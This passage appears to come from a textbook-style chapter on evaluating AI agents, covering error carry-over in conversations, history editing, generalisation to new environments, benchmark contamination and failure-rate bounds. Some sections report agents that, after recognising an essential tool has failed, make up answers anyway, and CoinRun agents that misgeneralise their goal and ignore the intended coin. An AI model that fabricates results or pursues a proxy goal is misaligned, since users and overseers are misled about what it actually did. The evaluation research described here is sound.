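### New mistakes and inherited ones

The running-sum score deliberately ignores mistakes that a model carries forward, but these also matter in practice, for example to a shop that refunds the wrong order. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several kinds of error separately while Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag a duplicate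 instead of giving the sum.

Over 8,000 steps in 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. Its accuracy at copying and adding stayed about the same, but its rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The extra errors came from duplicates of records at least 150 steps old, which could occur only late in a run, and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as duplicates once it had seen many others. Duplicates of records 5 or 40 steps old did not get harder to recognise.

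The error rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left just five late errors on each of the two computers. A rising error rate therefore does not by itself establish self-conditioning, because later steps may be harder.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines, shortly after step 100. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 20 steps later. The running-sum scoring rule would treat this as one mistake followed by correct steps, even though all the later counts were wrong. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count, usually at the next step.

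The instructions required the model to carry a number forward, so continuing from the last number was reasonable. But this meant the model could not recover from a counting error without outside help. In a harder version with irrelevant text before every message, a single reminder after the first error fixed the count for the rest of the run in only 4 of 15 cases.

Models can also adopt an answer already in the conversation instead of working it out themselves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations and found that performance fell by 10% to 62%, depending on the model. It fell further when more turns contained mistakes. On multiple-choice science questions, models often repeated the planted wrong answer, even though the researchers had picked it at random from the options. Models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the conversation, whether or not it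 was correct.

### One instruction, given whole or in pieces

In ordinary conversations, people often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies this by cutting 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the production rate, the target and the melting rate, with at most one of these facts per message. A simulated user chooses the shard that best fits the conversation and rewords it.

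The same instruction can then appear in several forms. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the six kinds of task:

| How the model receives the instruction | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message repeating them all | 76.6 |

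Across 15 models and six kinds of task, delivering the pieces of each prompt over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Putting the pieces in a single message kept 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The last row of the table comes closest to isolating the effect of history. By the end of the conversation, GPT-4o has received the same information in one message as in the second row, but it scores 14 points lower. Either the content or the length of the preceding conversation must account for the difference.

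Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. When the instruction came in pieces instead of all at once, the 90th percentile of a model's scores was only 16% lower, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the facts, fill in the missing facts with assumptions and then rely too much on that first attempt.

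Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, which seems to conflict with the running-sum result. But in the running sum, a model can ignore its earlier answers and still work out the total from the words it has received. In a sharded conversation, the first message doesn't contain enough information for a correct answer, so the model has to ask a question or guess. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

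The 39% loss does not measure the harm done by the model's own replies, because the sharded version also changes the point at which the model receives each fact.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the effect of the replies themselves by editing finished sharded conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

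Removing the models' replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). The same five models scored on average about 0.19 lower with sharded instructions than with whole ones, so removing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel. Blanking the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier replies contained usable code. Blanking also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

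Blanking also makes the history much shorter, which could help by itself. On 264 conversations, Li and colleagues therefore compared the single word with the same word repeated until each reply had its original word count. The gains were 0.069 and 0.068, so the shorter history was not the reason. (The two versions could still differ in their number of tokens.)

A model may also give a different answer because it gets a second try. To check this, the researchers had Qwen3-14B write new final answers to 40 conversations without changing the histories. Blanking the earlier replies gave scores 0.358 higher than these reruns. This is strong evidence of an effect in these conversations, but the researchers chose them from cases where the model had done badly, so a typical conversation would gain less.

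They also tested which replies mattered by replacing one at a time. They kept everything before the chosen reply the same, and the model regenerated all its later replies to the user's recorded messages. At least one replacement improved the final score in 151 of 237 conversations (63.7%).

This is the share that a single edit improved among conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the whole instruction, not among all conversations. From 977 such conversations, the researchers took up to eight for each combination of model and task, so rare kinds of failure counted as much as common ones. A failed pass-or-fail task can't get a lower score, so any change in its result counts as an improvement.

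They also tried about six replacements per conversation, and one success was enough. If each replacement had an independent 15% chance of succeeding by luck alone, about 62% of conversations would have at least one success.

On average, 31.5% of the individual replacements in a conversation improved the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. In the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, replacing a single reply raised the score by an average of 0.085 compared with plain reruns. It helped in 57 of 219 cases and hurt in 35. The effects were only partly repeatable. When Li and colleagues ran the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations twice more, 43 of the 60 gave the same kind of result all three times.

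All these experiments keep the user's messages fixed. If the shop blanks its agent's message about a garden hose, the customer's recorded reply is still "No, a kettle". The edited conversation then contains a correction of something nobody said and omits what the customer would have written instead. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the effect of the model's replies given those recorded messages.

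### Real chats

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) edited the histories of real conversations between people and chatbots. They had four models answer the same user messages with different parts of the history, then used GPT-5 to judge each answer against the one written with the full history. Replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often gave answers at least as good. Keeping only the previous exchange was often enough too. Removing all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages reduced quality slightly, and removing the whole history reduced it a lot.

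Much of the history was unnecessary, since 36.4% of the user's follow-up messages made sense on their own. The fact that text can be deleted without harm therefore does not show that the text was harmful.

Huang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of damage by using a language model to detect errors and habits carried over from earlier replies, which they call context pollution. It found them in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%). In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model's t-SNE code kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

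The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text or code of the same length. All 96 flagged problems they retested disappeared. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies, not the length of the conversation, caused the problems. But the judge was looking for material carried over from those replies, and the replacement left little to carry over. The length-matched comparison by Li and colleagues is better evidence because it measured whether the final answers were right.

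In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the conversation histories came from whichever chatbot the person had used, so the earlier replies given to each model were mostly another system's. When they used each model's own replies instead, removing those replies often made little difference to quality.

### When the world still holds the mistake

If a failed action leaves an agent's environment unchanged, an experimenter can add that action to the history without altering anything else. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) did this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Inserting failed actions and their error messages lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points compared with matched runs. The comparison matters because a difficult task can cause both more errors and more failures in unedited runs.

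Editing an agent's history is riskier when its mistake has changed the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, saved 319 runs in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had just entered a wrong value. They restored each grid exactly, including the wrong value, edited the agent's history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

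The models got 66% of the next few entries right after a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have already entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This lowered the score from 50% with the unedited history to 44%. Both edits included the correct value, but the rewritten history also made the work look finished. The edits differed in other ways, including who appeared to be speaking, so the exact cause of the different results is uncertain.

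In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had changed a database. They varied whether the change was really there and whether the software's message reported success or failure. These are the shares of tasks that the same two models then completed:

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |

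A true message gave the better result in both rows. In the refund case, deleting the digits 41827 from the conversation would leave the stranger's order open in the software. An evaluator who edits only the text may therefore test the agent in a situation that neither the agent nor the human staff would produce.

Researchers can also reset the environment and leave the conversation unchanged. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on 68 data-analysis projects averaging 33 requests each. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a project. In the largest group of long-horizon errors, the agent's latest step was right but used a wrong result from earlier. Later requests also depended on more of the previous work, so accumulated mistakes don't explain the whole drop.

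When Xu and colleagues cleared the agent's stored variables and results partway through a run, runs that had done badly without a reset improved slightly, and runs that had done well got much worse. The reset may have removed wrong results in the first group and useful ones in the second. However, grouping runs by their original scores would produce some of this pattern on any rerun, because unusually good or bad luck tends not to repeat.

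### Measured drift in coding agents

Planted mistakes show how a model reacts to a changed history, but not how far its own histories move away from an expert's. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured this for agents that fix software bugs. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two smaller models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the expert's runs. The researchers chose 10 bugs and generated 50 runs per model.

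At each turn, they used an embedding model to turn the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers. They fitted a normal distribution to groups of ten student histories and another to groups of ten expert histories, then calculated the Fréchet distance between the two:

$$\lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

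Here $\mu_S$ and $\mu_E$ are the average positions of the student's and expert's histories, and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ describe how the histories spread around those averages. The distance is zero if the two distributions are the same.

For both students, the distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Ten histories are far too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions precisely, but this imprecision is unlikely to explain the growth, because the distance between different groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low. The students had therefore moved into histories unlike the ones they had trained on, which is covariate shift.

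The distance doesn't show whether the student's histories were worse, because a student that wrote in a different style or examined the files in another order would also move away from the expert. A training experiment gives better evidence that the drift matters. In a variation on DAgger, Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each task and had the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. They then trained the larger student on only the expert's part of the successful runs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary expert runs.

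On a benchmark of 500 real bugs, this student solved 39.0%, 23 more bugs than a student trained only on a similar number of ordinary expert runs. Some of that difference could be due to chance. Runs in which the expert took over from the student fixed 62% of the training bugs, compared with 36% for runs by the student alone, so a better model could still recover from many of the student's histories.

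### Correct histories as worked examples

A supplied history can raise a score even if the model would have made no mistakes of its own. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina et al., 2025) tests whether models call the right software functions in 109 conversations written by people. Before each scored turn, the model receives the correct conversation up to that point, including all earlier function calls and their results. By a late turn, it has seen several examples of how the benchmark's writers choose functions and fill in their details.

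Alkhouli and colleagues warn that models can learn from these examples, "causing an artificial inflation in model performance for later turns". They suspect this happened with Llama 3.1 405B, which appeared to do better in longer conversations. The evidence is weak, because they did not measure the inflation separately and only 25 of the test cases came after more than ten user turns.

In the refund case, suppose the human staff always enter order numbers without spaces. By the fifth step of a recorded file, the agent can copy that format from the staff's earlier entries. In use, it would have only its own entries to copy, so if it had typed a space at step 2, it could repeat that mistake. The shop can estimate how much the staff's entries inflate the agent's score by comparing its scores on the same kinds of late steps after staff histories and after its own. As with DAgger, staff would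 have to supply the right answers for the agent's histories.

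## Tests in environments the system has not seen

Editing an agent's history leaves it in the same shop, with the same order software and refund rules. If the developers sell the agent to other shops, both $\mu$ and $P$ will change. To estimate how well it will work there, they need to test it in a sample of shops, because adding test customers in the first shop can't provide that information.

### Families of environments

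Researchers describe such a sample as a family of environments indexed by a parameter $c$, the context. Each context fixes a starting distribution $\mu_c$, a rule $P_c$ for how the environment responds, and a way of scoring runs. For a shop, $c$ might contain the refund period, the format of order numbers and the version of the order software. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a video game with computer-generated levels, where the context is the level. They also apply it to WebShop, a simulated online store with more than a million real products, where the context is the customer's instruction, which determines what counts as the right purchase.

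Let $V_c(\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ in environment $c$. Developers train the agent on one set of contexts and test it on another, without further training in the test environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the difference between training and test performance, the generalisation gap, as a measure of generalisation:

$$G(\pi)=\frac{1}{|C_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{train}}}V_c(\pi)-\frac{1}{|C_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{test}}}V_c(\pi)$$

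Training and test environments can have no contexts in common but still come from the same distribution, as in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024). The argument for held-out tests then applies to whole environments instead of individual examples. For example, if the training shops have refund periods between 14 and 30 days, a new shop with a 21-day period is another draw from the same distribution.

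A shop with a 60-day period is outside the training range. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls testing inside the range interpolation and testing outside it extrapolation. A test can combine the two by keeping one parameter inside its training range and moving another outside. Sampling arguments do not cover extrapolation, so a good score at 60 days is evidence about performance at 60 days, and applying it to 90 days requires an assumption about how the agent works.

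### Procgen and the number of training levels

Until about 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same Atari games, where an agent repeatedly meets nearly identical situations. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. The program randomises the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear, so it can produce as many new test levels as an evaluator wants.

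Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps each time, and tested them on held-out levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on the held-out ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The standard test uses 500, partly to save computing time and partly because generalisation starts to appear at about that number. In some games the gap was small only because the agents also did badly on the training levels, so the gap should be reported together with the test score.

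Another experiment imitated the Atari arrangement by always presenting the levels in the same order. An agent moved on when it completed a level and started again from the first when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, almost nothing the agents had learned worked on other levels.

The choice of test can also change which training method looks best. Mediratta and colleagues trained agents on recordings of Procgen play. When they trained and tested on a single level with recordings of mixed quality, offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the recorded rewards, matched or beat behavioural cloning in most games. When they trained on many levels and tested on new ones, behavioural cloning did better. Recordings from more levels improved scores on new levels, but more recordings without more variety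 did not.

### Starting an agent where it would not go

An evaluator can also keep an environment's rules and change where the agent starts. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide starting states into those the agent reaches by itself, those only some other policy would reach, and those the rules allow but no policy can reach from the usual start. They tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along a grid, earns points for each line segment covered for the first time, and must avoid five enemies.

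To produce states that another policy would reach, the researchers had the agent take over games partway through from human players or differently trained agents, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions. They wrote their own version of the game to create the unreachable states, which let them move the player, shift or remove enemies, and fill in segments before play began.

In one example, starting with one segment already filled cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the board. In such games the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. Two of the alterations did not make the game much harder to learn. Agents trained with some segments already filled earned 77% of the normal reward, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%. But agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, so poor results in that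 condition are weak evidence of poor generalisation.

Starting every training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled the system's reward, both in tests from human starting points and in the altered games. This takes less work than DAgger because no expert has to label the new states.

A score from such starting states does not estimate $J(\pi)$, because the states don't come from the policy's own state distribution. The score matters most when someone else can put the agent in an unusual position, such as when a staff member hands it a half-finished refund. Witty and colleagues tested one game and one family of learning algorithms, so the tenfold loss is an example of what can happen, not a typical figure.

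### The moved coin

Training on many levels doesn't prepare an agent for a change in a feature that was the same in all of them. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then tested them with the coin in random places.

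On the new levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ran past the coin, which the designers had intended as the goal. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward throughout training. They would also earn the same reward on any number of held-out levels from the original generator, so a standard Procgen test could not have distinguished the two behaviors.

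A third possibility was that the agents had learned to go to the wall behind the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

The success rate alone would have been misleading in a replication, *CoinRun* (2023). The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have hit it by accident in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent died or got stuck less often.

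Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. They test whether a trajectory is more probable under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. If it is, and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. They could compute this only in a small grid world, where a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a single route and got stuck had a probability of 0.07.

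A little variety in training prevented most of the failure in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins in any part of it. A maze game required more variety, as Langosco and colleagues found when they trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner and then gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

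The refund agent could have the same problem. If every complaint in the training shops was justified, an agent that checks whether a refund is due would score the same as one that always issues a refund, even across a thousand shops. Only a test that includes unjustified complaints can distinguish the two, so someone has to anticipate such complaints when designing the test.

### Language-model agents in new environments

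According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), developers typically train and test language-model agents in a narrow set of fixed environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, then tested each model in all five, including the four it had not been trained in. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld (a household simulation), BabyAI (a grid world), a search-engine question task, and a text version of Minecraft crafting.

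Training in one environment raised the smaller model's score there by an average of 51 points and the larger model's by 41, with a maximum gain of 78.6. In the other four environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. The models generalized much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

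The effect of training varied widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Training on search questions raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, perhaps because both tasks involve searching. Training in BabyAI instead lowered it to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

Evaluators can easily treat a new layout as a new environment. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained in ALFWorld completed 66.7% of tasks in ALFWorld homes it had not seen in training, but only 5.7% of tasks in WebShop, which it had not seen either.

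Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up places and do calculations with software tools, then tested it with changed tools. After 800 steps of training on recorded runs, its accuracy was 50.4 points lower than with the original tools when a familiar tool's description prohibited its use, 45.3 points lower when a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of a replacement, and 28.0 points lower when the tools had to run in the opposite order. When an essential tool failed and there was no alternative, only 0.2% of the model's responses acknowledged that it couldn't answer.

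Models trained by reinforcement learning mostly performed better, though they too did badly when the order was reversed. They often recognised that an essential tool had failed and then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest they did this because every training problem had a solution.

Adding altered runs to the recorded data reduced the three losses to 4.1, 5.3 and 9.8 points and raised the rate of justified refusals to 99.6%. The altered runs included redirections to other tools and fatal errors, the same kinds of change as in the tests, but the researchers generated these runs without using the tests' specific variations. The result is therefore good evidence about new samples from the broadened training distribution, but weaker evidence about kinds of change absent from the training data.

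**Changed websites.** Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. The tasks and content are the same in every version. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a small language model, in per cent:

| Versions used in training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
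| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on v1, the oldest design, raised the score on v1 by one point and roughly halved the score on v5, a modern design with pop-up advertisements and icons in place of text. Training on five versions raised the score on the sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. Variety may not explain the whole gain, because the five-version model also had about five times as many training runs, and Ishmam and Marino found that more runs helped. But the amount of data can't explain why training on v1 made the model worse on v5 than no training.

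A redesign changes many things at once, but *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to change a single control on a page, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. The request and the conditions for success stay the same, so the difference in success rates between the two versions measures sensitivity to that control. The published results do not separate the original tasks from the variants, so the size of this effect is still unknown.

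It is hard to show that a model trained on much of the public internet has not seen a test environment. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, takes its tasks from twelve public Python projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites OpenAI tests in which every frontier model examined could reproduce the reference solution or exact problem details for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses 100 new tasks written by experts and keeps 76 of them private.

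*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguises software projects, for example by changing the names in their code, to measure how much a model's familiarity with them helps. The disguise lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Similar changes did not lower success on newer tasks held out by date, so most of the loss probably came from removing familiar cues rather than from making the work harder.

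### What a simple search agent can do

The variety of tasks matters as well as the variety of environments. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of about 90% on WebVoyager, a test of web agents on 15 live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. Without using the site in any other way, the agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

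Xue and colleagues then assembled Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The search agent solved 22% of 100 sampled tasks. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, but only 18% of the medium tasks and 3% of the hard ones. Its score on the easy tasks is close to its WebVoyager score, so the difference between its scores on the two benchmarks is probably due more to longer tasks than to the extra sites.

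The best full agent that Xue and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61% of the new tasks. The drop from about 90% on WebVoyager has other causes too. People judged the new runs, while WebVoyager used an automatic judge that often disagreed with people, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google. The search agent's scores are more useful as a baseline, like the coins collected by accident in CoinRun, because an agent that scores 60% on WebVoyager might be only slightly better than a search engine.

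### Counting environments instead of episodes

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes in 20 environments, 50 in each. Episodes in the same environment tend to have similar results, because some environments are easier than others. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of a score and $\rho$ the fraction of it that comes from differences between environments, which is also the correlation between two episodes in the same environment. With $k$ environments and $m$ episodes in each, the variance of the average is

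$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{k}+\frac{1-\rho}{km}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

For $km$ independent episodes it would be $\sigma^2/(km)$. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{1000}{1+49\times0.3}\approx 64$$

when $\rho=0.3$. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, whereas treating the episodes as independent would give 1.6. More episodes in the same environments hardly help, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $k/\rho$, which is about 67 here:

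| Environments | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the correlation within a software project were also 0.3, the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench would carry roughly as much information about other projects as 40 tasks, each from a different project. They would carry less if a few projects supplied most of the tasks.

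The formula assumes that the environments are a random sample from the family the claim covers. It overstates the uncertainty when two agents are compared in the same environments, because much of the difference in difficulty between environments cancels out. In that case, $\rho$ should be the correlation between the differences in their scores.

What counts as an environment depends on the claim. Procgen provides a large sample of levels for testing claims about new levels of the same games, but only 16 games for testing claims about new games. Xi and colleagues' result about transfer to unfamiliar environments is based on five environments.

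### What a generalisation claim should state

Evaluators who report results in "unseen" environments should specify what was new and to which agent. *MemCo* (2026), which tests agents on household tasks, counts an environment as unseen if the agent under test has gathered no experience there, even if other agents have and share it through a common memory. This is separate from whether the room layout is new.

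A claim about performance in unseen environments also needs to name the family of environments, how the evaluator chose the test environments from it, and how many there were. For the refund agent, a usable claim might be: "The agent resolved 81% of cases (95% interval 74% to 88%) in 40 shops, with 12 cases per shop. The shops were drawn at random from the 3,000 that use this order software, and none of them supplied training data." That interval assumes a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same shop. Publishing each shop's score would let readers check the correlation and see whether the agent failed completely in a few shops.

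The developers should also report the score of a trivial policy, such as one that refunds everyone. They should list the features that never varied, such as the format of order numbers, because the claim does not extend to shops where those features differ. Even within the family, 81% is an average over randomly drawn shops, and finding the shop where the agent does worst requires a deliberate search.

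## Searching for the conditions under which a system fails

Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 independent test conversations without once refunding the wrong order. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

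For the shop this bound is 0.3%, so an agent that handles 10,000 cases a month could still make 30 wrong refunds in that time. The 1995 article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, or about 96 million runs. The runs also have to represent real use, and 50 repeats of 20 tasks don't count as 1,000 independent runs.

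### The mileage calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, made the classic calculation of this kind. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. These are the distances a self-driving fleet would have to cover to support three claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
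|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. The last row is for a fleet that really is 20% safer and a test with a 20% chance of failing to detect it. With 5 billion miles, the test would have a 50% chance of failing to detect it. Strictly, the count starts again with every software update.

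Evaluators can find failures sooner by making the tests harder. One failure in a hard test proves the failure is possible. To estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, evaluators must also know how much more likely each run was in the test than it would be in ordinary use.

### Adaptive stress testing

Simulators use random numbers for whatever the tested system does not control, such as wind or other drivers. In adaptive stress testing, a learner chooses these disturbances instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close:

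1. Set up a simulated encounter between two aircraft.
2. At each time step, let the learner choose what the pilots do when they are not following an instruction. Look up the probability of that choice in a statistical model of real flights.
3. If the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision, give the learner a large reward. If they don't, subtract their closest distance from its score.
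4. Repeat, favouring choices that have scored well or that the learner has rarely tried, and keep the best run.

If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, the learner's total score is

$$\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E&\text{if the run ends in a failure}\\-d&\text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is the reward for a failure and $d$ the closest distance. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so among runs that fail, the most probable one scores highest. Without this term, a search on a driving system might return only crashes in which an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid.

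The learner does not need access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program, so they let the learner choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. They could then reproduce any failure by replaying its seeds.

A search of 100 encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, found a near collision in 18. In one, the system told a pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

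The encounters started in dangerous positions and the learner then chose the pilots' worst plausible behaviour, so the 18% is not a collision rate. In about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had 1.7 near collisions per 10,000, which is roughly a thousandth of 18%. The search found no failure in the other 82 encounters, but Lee and colleagues point out that such a result can mean either that no failure was reachable or that the search missed one.

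The "most likely failure" that a search reports is only the most likely one it found. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search used in earlier work, and did so more efficiently. The disturbance model also limits which failures a search can find. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so their search could not find a failure that required a faulty sensor.

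Developers can check an update with a variant of the method that runs the old and new systems in parallel simulators and rewards the learner for disturbances that make only the new one fail. Another way to save simulation time is to train a model that takes little compute to predict which scenarios will cause failures. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects such a model after each live result and uses it to choose the next scenario, balancing scenarios predicted to be dangerous against unexplored ones.

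### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces failures more often than they would normally occur, then weights the results to correct for this. The weights are the same as in the estimator for logged conversations, but here the evaluator chooses the policy that produces the data.

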